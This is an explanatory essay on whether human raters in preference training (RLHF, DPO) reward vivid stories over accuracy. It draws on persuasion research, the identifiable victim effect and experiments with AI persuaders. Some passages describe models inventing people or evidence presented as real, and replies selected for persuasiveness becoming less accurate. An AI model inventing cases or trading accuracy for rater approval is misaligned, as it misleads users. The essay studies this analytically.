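# Do human raters reward vivid stories over accurate facts when they train AI models?

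## The question and how preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI language models on people's judgments of which answers are better. A rater (called a "labeler" or "annotator" in some papers) sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The developer records these choices, called preference data, and uses them to train the model towards the kind of answer that raters pick. The method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice or explaining something well. It also trains the model towards anything else that sways raters, which may include a good story.

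*Lecture 2* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF illustrates a comparison with two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The winning answer is plain and correct: molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The losing answer is a vague line about light and "stuff", so the choice is easy. It could be harder if the rival answer were a well-written story with a false explanation. For example, six-year-old Ines is out on her grandfather's fishing boat and asks him why the sky is blue. He scoops up some water, lets it run through his fingers and tells her that the sky is only a reflection of the sea, which is why it goes grey in a storm. The answer ends by assuring the user that the grandfather was right, but he was wrong, because the sky is just as blue over a desert.

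A rater who knows some physics would presumably choose the plain answer. A rater who is forty comparisons into a shift and half remembers hearing that the sky gets its color from the sea might well choose the story about the boat. The vote records only which text the rater preferred, so it isn't obvious what a model would learn from a vote for the story. It could learn to explain things through people, write more warmly, repeat the wrong theory of the sky, or invent family members.

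### From votes to a trained model

Preference training starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers trained it to imitate answers that people wrote. They give this model a prompt, sample several answers and ask raters to compare them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the training yielded far more comparisons.

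Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the winning answer only has to be preferred to the others shown. All of them may be wrong. OpenAI's contractors could also mark an answer as containing made-up information, but the formula Ouyang and colleagues used to fit their reward model includes only the comparisons.

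That reward model is the next stage. It is a second model, often a copy of the first with a new output layer, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually connect rewards to votes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have long used, as Sun, Shen and Ton note, to rate players in board games and sports:

P(A preferred to B) = s(r_A − r_B)

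Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change them.

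Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the raters' votes. For each pair, the loss is −log s(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point higher and about 1.31 if it scores that answer one point lower, so most of the correction comes from pairs the model orders wrongly. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues fitted reward models to some of their raters and tested them on the others, the models predicted the unseen raters' choices about 70 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the raters they had learned from. A reward model therefore probably learns tastes that most raters share, but not quirks peculiar to one rater.

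The last stage trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the quantity to maximise:

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Without this penalty, the policy could produce odd texts on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or give the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

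Ideal training would end with each answer's starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. If the boat story's reward exceeds the plain answer's by β, the odds of the model telling the story rather than giving the plain answer rise by a factor of about 2.7. With a small β, a mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the policy directly, making chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than they were under the starting model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, so raters' tastes can also reach the policy this way.

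Human votes are now one of several training signals. An AI model can compare answers in place of a person, and the balance between human and AI votes in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists rewards from automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and coding, and from rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one at a time. Some training methods leave people out of the reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and checks by computer code, and uses the votes of three ordinary users only as a sanity check on the results.

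Human votes still play a part in training, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Automatic checks are also least useful for the kinds of answers where a story is most tempting. A program can check a sum more easily than an explanation for a child or advice to a worried parent. For work that is hard to check automatically, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference votes and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision.

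### Accuracy, vividness and the rate between them

Vividness, for present purposes, is the degree to which a text is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging, whether or not it is true. The simplest way to ask whether raters put it ahead of accuracy is to write the reward as a sum of two parts:

r = w_a × accuracy + w_v × vividness

One extra point of accuracy raises the reward by the weight w_a, and one extra point of vividness raises it by the weight w_v. The exchange rate, w_v / w_a, is the number of points of accuracy that a rater in effect gives up for one more point of vividness.

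Suppose the plain answer about the sky scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 2 for vividness, while the boat story scores 6 and 8. The story is three points less accurate and six points more vivid, so the two answers tie when the exchange rate is 0.5. With w_a = 0.4 and w_v = 0.1, the exchange rate is 0.25, the plain answer leads by 0.6, and by the Bradley-Terry formula it wins about 65 per cent of the votes. If w_v rises to 0.3 and raters value accuracy as much as before, the exchange rate becomes 0.75, and the story leads by 0.6 and wins about 65 per cent of the votes.

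When a reward model learns from votes, nobody sets the weight of each criterion by hand. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which trained a reward model to judge plans for undoing damage done by AI agents, points out that such a model learns from the votes how people balance several criteria. Rubrics make that balance explicit, as in *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on training models to give feedback on essays, which gives each criterion its own weight.

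Treating the reward as a sum of two parts is still a simplification. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the qualities a single reward number has to reflect, and raters may well give accuracy more weight in a question about medicines than in one about the sky. The words "in effect" are also needed, because a rater who misses the grandfather's mistake casts the same vote as one who spots it and votes for him anyway, and the reward model can't distinguish the two.

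The claim that raters like vivid answers can mean that they choose the livelier of two equally accurate answers, or that they choose the livelier answer even when it is less accurate. Lambert gives a classroom example of the first, in which an annotator prefers an answer that gives "Paris" along with a date and a mention of the Eiffel Tower over one that gives only "Paris". That preference does no harm if the date is right. He also defends style more generally in *Appendix B. Beyond ‘Just Style’*, from Manning's print edition of his book, on the ground that it is "intertwined with what the information is". An explanation that a reader can picture may be a better explanation.

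Only the claim that vividness can outweigh errors would mean that raters reward stories *over* facts. In the two-part formula, the two claims differ in degree, because any positive weight on vividness implies that a rater would accept some loss of accuracy, perhaps a tiny one, for a more vivid answer. A study that compares equally accurate answers can therefore show that w_v is above zero, but not how much accuracy raters would give up for vividness. To estimate that, researchers need pairs in which they know the more vivid answer is less accurate.

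Developers can also tell raters in writing how to weigh truthfulness against other qualities. In the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that truthfulness usually came before helpfulness. But raters were to prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice. For the votes that trained the model, the instructions had put helpfulness above truthfulness. So a low weight on accuracy in preference data may come from the instructions as much as from raters' tastes. Helpfulness isn't the same as vividness, though, and rambling counted against an answer under the evaluation instructions.

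On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what the source text contains, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3, the model it was built from. It improved even though the raters whose votes were used to train it put helpfulness first. Some of the improvement may have come from the human-written answers that InstructGPT imitated first, and a summary leaves less room for invented stories than an open question does.

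### Vividness, narrative, emotional tone and invention

The boat story is vivid, but it also has three other properties that people tend to confuse with vividness, and each can occur on its own.

A narrative is an account of connected events that happen to particular characters. It can be dull, as in "Lord Rayleigh worked out a law of scattering in 1871 and came back to the problem in 1899." A text can also be vivid without any characters, as in "Blue light ricochets around the sky like a pinball while most of the red goes straight through."

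Emotional tone is the feeling that the wording expresses. "What a lovely thing to wonder about!" can precede a right or wrong answer, and it gives the reader nothing to picture. Vivid writing often has a strong tone too, so a study that finds raters favour warm answers may show only that they like friendliness, not that they like stories.

Invention means presenting a made-up person, event or example as real. Ines would be harmless if the answer began with "imagine a girl", because a labelled hypothetical deceives nobody. Invention doesn't need colour, either: a made-up survey of 2,000 schoolchildren, reported to one decimal place, is as flat as prose gets. And it is separate from getting the science wrong. An invented grandfather could explain scattering perfectly, in which case whoever scores the answer for accuracy has to decide whether a fictitious old man counts as an error. (He should,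 if the reader is meant to believe in him.)

Some prompts call for invention. About 46 per cent of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model asked the model to generate some text, and the sample prompts include a request for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal. Raters should reward vivid detail and made-up characters in response to requests like that. The same reward model also scores answers to factual questions, so researchers have to test whether it distinguishes between the two kinds of request.

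To get from a rater's liking for Ines to a model that prefers stories to facts, and fills them with people who never existed, takes a chain of premises:

1. Stories persuade people better than plain facts do.
2. One identified victim moves people more than a statistic about many.
3. Raters miss factual errors in the answers they compare.
4. Preference data reward vividness, even at some cost in accuracy.
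5. Training amplifies what the preference data reward.
6. The trained model's answers come to include invented cases presented as real.

The premises about stories and victims come from research on people in general, most of whom were never asked to grade an answer. They offer a reason why raters might favor vivid stories over accurate facts, but the argument could hold without them if preference data showed this directly. It does depend on the fourth premise, because a reward model trained on raters' votes can learn the preference only from those votes.

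## Whether stories persuade better than facts

In *Human Inference* (1980), Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross proposed that people give vivid information more weight than it deserves. They counted information as more vivid if it concerned something close to the reader in time or space. Nisbett's example was a car buyer who chooses a Volvo because a consumer magazine's survey of hundreds of owners found it reliable. Then someone at a party tells the buyer about a brother-in-law whose Volvo kept breaking down. The story adds only one car to a survey of hundreds, so it should hardly affect the decision, but many buyers would start looking at other cars.

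Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little support for the hypothesis that vivid information is more persuasive. Colourful wording mostly persuaded people no better than dull wording, and adding pictures rarely helped. The main exception was case histories, which often persuaded people better than statistics did. This is presumably why Clark, Green and Simons count the review as evidence for stories in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (2019). But case histories may have done better because people are bad at using statistics, not because the histories were vivid. If stories do persuade better than plain facts, the reason is probably their narrative form rather than vividness in general.

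### Absorption in a story

Green and Timothy Brock had earlier proposed that stories persuade through what they called transportation. A transported reader pictures the events, feels for the characters and pays little attention to anything else. Such a reader is less able and less willing to argue with what the story implies. *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists two other ways transportation leads to belief: the events feel like real experience, and they arouse strong feelings.

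Green and Brock published four experiments in 2000, with 97, 69, 274 and 258 participants. In their best-known story, a psychiatric patient kills a student's little sister at a shopping mall. Participants read it, reported how absorbed they had been, and answered questions about related matters, such as how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story suggested. They also marked fewer passages when asked to mark anything that seemed false to them. In the last experiment, some participants got reading instructions designed to make them less absorbed, and the story had less effect on their beliefs.

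Green and Brock also told some readers that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. The label generally didn't change how absorbed readers were or what they came to believe. So an answer about Ines and her grandfather that opened with "imagine a girl" would be more honest, but perhaps no less persuasive.

These experiments help explain how a story might persuade, but they compare more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones, not stories with facts. Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of controlling it, and people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily. Their story was also pages long, while an anecdote in a chatbot's answer may be only two sentences. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, suggests that some experiments with corrective stories may have found no effect because the stories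 were short.

### Stories against statistics

Many experiments have tested whether stories or statistics persuade people more when both support the same conclusion. Meta-analyses, which combine many such experiments, have produced conflicting results.

Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled 15 experiments in 1997 and found that statistics persuaded slightly better than stories. The correlation (r) between the type of evidence and persuasion was about 0.10. That corresponds to a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation between the two groups' averages (d ≈ 0.2), which is usually called small.

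The results look much better for stories in a 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, but O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) point out in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* that its studies compared people who read a story with people who read nothing on the subject. Stories shifted beliefs (r = 0.17, from 37 studies), attitudes (0.19, from 40), intentions (0.17, from 28) and behaviour (0.23, from only five). These results show that stories persuade better than no message, but not whether they persuade better than facts.

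A Japanese trial of messages about the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, shows how much the comparison matters. In *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients’ and Mothers’ Narratives*, mothers who read statistics, with or without a story from a patient or from a patient's mother, became more willing to have their daughters vaccinated than mothers who read nothing. Judged against silence, the stories worked. Judged against statistics alone, they added nothing significant. (The mothers who read only statistics had been the most willing at the start, which may have hidden some benefit from the stories.)

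In a 2015 meta-analysis, Zebregs and colleagues explained part of the disagreement by analysing beliefs, attitudes and intentions separately. Statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because statistics change what people think about a subject and stories change how they feel about it, and feelings matter more for what people intend to do. For example, a smoker might be convinced by a mortality table that cigarettes kill, but plan to quit only after hearing the story of a neighbour's death.

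Emotional stakes may explain more of it. Freling and colleagues pooled about 60 studies in 2020 and found that statistics did better than anecdotes when readers had little emotional involvement, but worse when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* reports experiments on vitamin B-12 injections that partly fit this pattern. People who read statistics and a negative anecdote tended to discount the statistics, but a positive anecdote made no difference. The Japanese trial fits less well, because cancer is a very severe threat and the stories still added nothing.

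Another explanation is involvement, meaning how much readers care about the issue and how hard they are willing to think about it. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which testimonials persuaded people with little involvement better than numbers did, and tired raters may respond the same way. But in their own study of audience responses to 9,244 videos on two Chinese websites, stories did not do best at either level of involvement. On the site whose users they took to be less involved, titles that told a story did worse than titles that combined a story with numbers. On the other site, titles with numbers did better than stories. This is weak evidence, since website is a crude measure of involvement and fewer than 1 per cent of the titles relied on numbers alone.

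O'Keefe and Hoeken give a reason to expect such mixed results. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies, of choices in persuasive writing, including stories or statistics, humour or no humour, and strong or weak threats. The typical choice had an average effect of about r = 0.10. For most choices, the plausible results of a new study ranged from a benefit to a harm, even after O'Keefe and Hoeken accounted for the conditions that were supposed to make the choice effective. A writer who always picks the form that is more persuasive on average will therefore often pick the less persuasive one. If raters respond as these participants did, they would prefer stories in some comparisons but not in others, and a reward model trained on their votes would not learn a simple rule in favour of stories.

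Stories have a clearer advantage in memory. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann gave people information about products either as a statistic, such as how many reviews were positive, or as a story about one reviewer's experience. They measured people's beliefs immediately and again a day later. Over that day, the effect on beliefs faded by 73 per cent for statistics and 32 per cent for stories. However, *Effects of Statistical and Narrative Health Claims on Consumer Food Product Evaluation* cites older work in which both kinds of message persuaded people at first, but the effect of statistics lasted longer.

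However, memory probably matters little to a rater's vote, because the rater has both answers on the screen and decides within minutes. It matters more for users, who may remember Ines's grandfather and his theory of the sky long after they have forgotten a correct explanation.

### Warmth and competence

A rater only has to judge an answer, not change their mind. The experiments by Clark and colleagues come closer to this task because they asked people what they thought of the person giving the advice. In the first experiment, 235 students read a conversation in which John asks a colleague, Dave, whether to open an account at a certain bank. In one version, Dave cites the bank's interest rate and the 80 per cent of customers who say they are satisfied. In the other, he talks about a friend whose banker patiently explained several loans and saved him thousands of dollars.

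On five-point scales, students rated the Dave who told the story as slightly warmer (3.80 against 3.70) and less competent (3.38 against 3.65). Differences in simple comparisons like these were not always statistically significant, but they were once Clark and colleagues accounted for people who thought Dave warm also tending to think him competent. The same pattern appeared in all five experiments. It didn't depend on how much participants enjoyed thinking or how easily they lost themselves in stories, and it held even when John had said he wanted to hear about customers' experiences.

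The last experiment resembles a rater's work most closely. Its 203 students read two passages side by side, both in favour of lessons in which pupils solve problems together. One passage told a story about a friend's science class and the other cited research. The students rated the storyteller 1.03 points warmer and the writer who used statistics 1.09 points more competent. Seeing both passages probably sharpened the contrast, though the change of topic may also have contributed.

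The students then chose one of the two writers as a partner. For a friendly chat with another pair, 52.9 per cent chose the storyteller, compared with 34.6 per cent for a competition against another pair. A rater might similarly prefer a story from someone comforting them but figures from someone explaining the sky.

Clark and colleagues also asked people how persuasive each piece of advice was, how good it was and how likely they were to follow it, which is close to what a rater decides. The statistical text scored slightly but not significantly higher for banking, education and classroom learning. For weight loss, the story scored clearly higher, at 5.37 to 4.63 out of seven. These scores show that people can find a storyteller warmer without thinking the advice any better. They can't show how stories compare with statistics in general, because Clark and colleagues tried to write texts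 of equal quality and each pair differed in content as well as form.

### When the persuader is an AI model

The largest test of storytelling by AI models comes from politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

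They also assigned each model a persuasion strategy at random. Under the basic prompt, the model only had to be as persuasive as it could. Under the information prompt, it had to use facts and evidence. Under other prompts, it had to tell stories, cite what other people think (social norms), appeal to the user's moral values (moral reframing), draw out the user's own views before arguing (deep canvassing), argue like a professional debater, or mix several strategies. The storytelling instructions in the mixed prompt were to open with a short, emotional story about someone the model had recently spoken to online, whom it presumably had to make up.

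| Prompt | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt, in percentage points | Checkable claims per conversation in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

On average, the storytelling prompt was as persuasive as the basic prompt. It did slightly better in the second study and slightly worse in the third, but neither difference was statistically significant. The information prompt was 27 per cent more persuasive than the basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of checkable claims explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions. But in the third study, the social-norms prompt produced nearly three times as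 many checkable claims as the basic prompt and was slightly less persuasive.

The most persuasive conversations tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check the claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). The model rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate overall. But for the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under the other prompts to 62 per cent under the information prompt. For GPT-4.5 in the third study, it fell from 82 to 72 per cent.

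Optimising for persuasion had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The reward model learned from changes of opinion, not from votes on answers, but the experiment still shows that selecting replies for their effect on people can make them slightly less accurate, even when nobody asks for errors.

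The errors themselves may not have been what persuaded people. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up evidence whenever a falsehood would be more persuasive than the truth. The share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, but the model was no more persuasive. The rise in errors was so small that this is a weak test of whether lies persuade. Fact-checkers may also have missed some inventions. They can look up a made-up survey, but they can check almost nothing about an unnamed woman who supposedly chatted with the model last week. Invented people could therefore be more common than the accuracy figures suggest.

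Later experiments cast doubt on the advantage of information, but they don't support an advantage for stories either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two experiments on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, in which 19,145 Americans took part. Some talked with one of seven models released in 2025. Chen and colleagues compared the information prompt from the British study with a plain request to persuade. In the first experiment, the information prompt moved 19.6 per cent of people on immigration, and the plain prompt moved 21.0 per cent. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3 per cent.

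The models behind these averages differed widely. In the second experiment, the information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Using explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people's opinions moved. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association, but a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind. These results weaken the case that facts persuade, but they do not show that stories persuade better, because Chen and colleagues did not test storytelling.

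### From being persuaded to preferring an answer

Even a reliable advantage for stories in these experiments would not show that raters prefer them, because the experiments measure whether a text changes readers' minds and raters judge which of two texts is better. A physicist comparing two explanations of why the sky is blue might vote for a story about a fishing boat because it is charming and suits a child, while still believing that scattering is the cause. A reader can also accept the conclusion of a dense list of figures but wish it were better written.

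Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans short social-media posts asking for donations to six cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts that each participant saw, and people had written the rest. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some of it away, and they rated how persuasive they found each post.

In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the average post by the model received 14.2 per cent of the bonus, compared with 12.7 per cent for one by a writer trained in behavioural science. In the second, with 642 participants, the figures were 13.3 per cent for the model and 10.5 per cent for members of the public competing for a prize. The difference in the first experiment was 0.15 cents per post.

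Whether a model or a person had written a post accounted for 1.6 and 2.1 per cent of the variation in rated persuasiveness in the two experiments, but only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in donations in each. Ratings and donations were only moderately correlated (0.34 and 0.38). Some of the gap may come from the design, because participants could rate all six posts highly but had only ten cents to divide among them. Still, a text can gain more in ratings than in its effect on behaviour. The model's posts also used more emotional and moral language than the human ones, but Caffier and colleagues did not vary that language separately or test stories, so it isn't clear what people liked about the model's posts.

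In the British political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how informative they had found the conversation. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, conversations under the information prompt scored 80 out of 100, against 71 under the other prompts, although a smaller share of their claims was accurate. People who judge an answer partly by how much they seem to learn from it could therefore reward one that makes a large number of confident claims, many of them wrong, even if it tells no story. But each participant rated a single conversation, mostly on a political question, rather than choosing between two answers.

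## The identifiable victim effect in people and in language models

Charities often raise money by telling the story of one child. This might work because, as the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968, the death of a particular person arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, but most of those feelings disappear when the death is only a statistic. Psychologists often illustrate the point with Jessica McClure, a small child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) points out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if it had gone to preventive health care.

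Raters might also respond more strongly to an identifiable victim than to a statistic. Suppose a user asks how serious a famine is. One answer correctly states how many people lack enough food, and the other opens with a hungry seven-year-old girl and gets the number wrong. If the girl's story moves raters enough, they could prefer the second answer.

The name "identifiable victim effect" covers two claims, which Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. One is about identifiability, or whether people know who the victim is, for example from a name or a photograph. The other is about singularity, or whether there is one victim or a group. Eight children with names and photographs are identified but not single, while "a sick child" is single but not identified. Comparing an appeal about one named girl with figures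 about millions changes both factors, so it can't show which one influenced donors.

### The original experiments

Vividness is one of four possible reasons for the effect that Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) considered in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*. An identified victim is easier to picture. She is certain to suffer, whereas a statistical victim is only likely to. She has already come to harm, which makes it easier to blame someone. And she is the only member of her group, so saving her saves everyone in it. According to Small and Loewenstein, the evidence was strong for this last explanation but weak for the other three, including vividness.

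Small and Loewenstein then tested identifiability without giving donors anything to picture. They gave each of 76 students $10 in tokens, then took the tokens back from half of them, chosen by lot. Students who kept their money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who their partner was. Students who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

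Small and Loewenstein ran a second experiment in airports, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh. They paid 234 people $5 for a survey and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families and said the charity either had already chosen one of them for a new house or would choose one later. Donors gave an average of $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

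Both experiments kept the number of recipients at one and gave every donor the same information about the recipient. They support a minimal form of the identifiability effect, but they provide little evidence about vivid writing, since a number on a slip of paper is not very vivid.

The best-known experiments changed much more at once. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) also paid people $5 for a survey and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced hunger or even starvation, and read a short description of her. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. In the first experiment, with 121 people, half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to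 statistics. In the third, with 159 people, one group read about Rokia and also saw the figures.

| Experiment | What donors read | Average donation out of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Rokia | $2.83 |
| First | Statistics | $1.17 |
| First | Lesson, then Rokia | $1.36 |
| First | Lesson, then statistics | $1.26 |
| Third | Rokia | $2.38 |
| Third | Statistics | $1.14 |
| Third | Rokia with statistics | $1.43 |

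Rokia's story alone raised more than twice as much as the statistics alone. But the lesson cut donations to her by more than half without raising donations to the statistical victims, and adding the statistics to her story reduced donations from $2.38 to $1.43. In another experiment, people who had just done some arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had described their feelings, while the task made no difference to donations for the statistical victims. A rater who is checking figures or working through a list of criteria may respond more like the people who had done arithmetic.

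The two appeals also differed in ways unrelated to identity. Participants shown Rokia's description read that the gift would change her life for the better, with an explanation of how the charity would help feed and educate her, while the statistics covered only the hunger. Everyone knew that the money would go towards relieving the food crisis, but some of Rokia's advantage could have come from a clearer account of what donations would do.

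In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested the effect of identifying a victim separately from the effect of there being only one. In the second of their three studies, 112 Israeli students read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive treatment. In each case, half of the students also got identifying details, such as names and pictures. Students offered about 47 per cent more for one identified child than for one unidentified child. They offered less for the eight children when they were identified, but that difference was not statistically significant. Kogut and Ritov concluded that identifying a victim increases giving mainly when there is only one. Majumder and colleagues later repeated this study.

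Each of their four conditions had fewer than about 30 students, though, and the offers varied so much that the standard deviation was larger than the average offer in both single-child conditions. The money was hypothetical in this study, but Majumder and colleagues report much the same result with real donations in the third study.

### The failed replications

Larger collections of evidence show a much weaker effect. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of r = 0.05, equivalent to about d = 0.10. At that size, whether a victim was identified would explain about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in how much people help. The three studies best able to detect a small effect all found almost none, including one with 12,802 participants that found a correlation of 0.004.

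Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed the same experiments in 2023 to correct for publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results and leave out null ones. Majumder and colleagues report that the corrected estimate was r = 0.002, and that the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no difference between the victims. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure.

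Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions. About half of these were in the four original conditions. Asked how much of $5 they would give, they offered an average of $2.75 for one identified child, $2.85 for one unidentified child, $2.72 for eight identified children and $2.70 for eight unidentified children. Neither identifying the children nor asking for help for one child rather than eight made a significant difference, and the two factors did not interact.

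Nationality mattered more. In the extra conditions, people offered an average of $2.94 for one identified American child and $2.58 for one identified Russian child. For groups of eight, they offered $2.80 for American children and $2.22 for Russian children. So participants were not simply ignoring the descriptions or picking amounts at random.

The main defence of the effect is that these replications asked people online about imaginary donations, while several of the original experiments offered people real cash in person. Saying you would give $3 costs nothing, so people may report what sounds decent instead of what they feel moved to do. The scale in the replication by Majumder and colleagues may also have hidden a difference, because it stopped at $5 and many people chose the maximum, including about 36 per cent in one condition. Kogut and Ritov had let students name any amount.

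This defence is somewhat convincing for the Rokia experiment and the experiments by Small and Loewenstein, since nobody seems to have repeated them closely with real money and a large sample. It is less convincing for Kogut and Ritov's second study, because the original also used imaginary money. The effect also doesn't always appear when donations are real. Majumder and colleagues list a 2022 study by Moche and colleagues that compared one victim with several. Its Swedish participants showed some sign of the effect in what they said they would give, but not in what they gave.

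Even if the defence is right, it gives little support to the argument about raters. A rater gives up no money by voting for an answer about a hungry girl, and many raters do paid tasks at a computer. In both respects they are more like the participants in the failed replications than a student holding five one-dollar bills.

### Victims compared side by side

Most of these experiments showed each person a single appeal, but a rater compares at least two answers. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, describes an experiment with dictionaries that shows why this could matter. One dictionary had 5,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the smaller, perfect one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger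 one. A torn cover looks bad on its own, but people can't easily tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary for comparison.

The number of victims, like the number of entries, may matter more when people can compare options. In another study by Kogut and Ritov, people who saw one identified child gave more than people who saw a group of identified children. People who saw both appeals gave the same amount to each, and when they had to choose one, more of them chose the group. All the children in that study were identified, so it varied only whether people saw one child or a group. Erlandsson ran ten studies with 9,187 participants in total. Two of them also varied identifiability, and in those, people did not prefer saving one identified patient to saving three unidentified ones.

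This is probably the closest that research on donations comes to a rater's task, and it suggests that comparing options weakens the pull of a single victim. But a rater chooses between texts, not patients. Two answers about the same famine concern the same number of hungry people, so a rater who picks the one that describes a girl isn't abandoning anyone else and has less reason to resist its emotional appeal.

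### Sixteen models and five dollars

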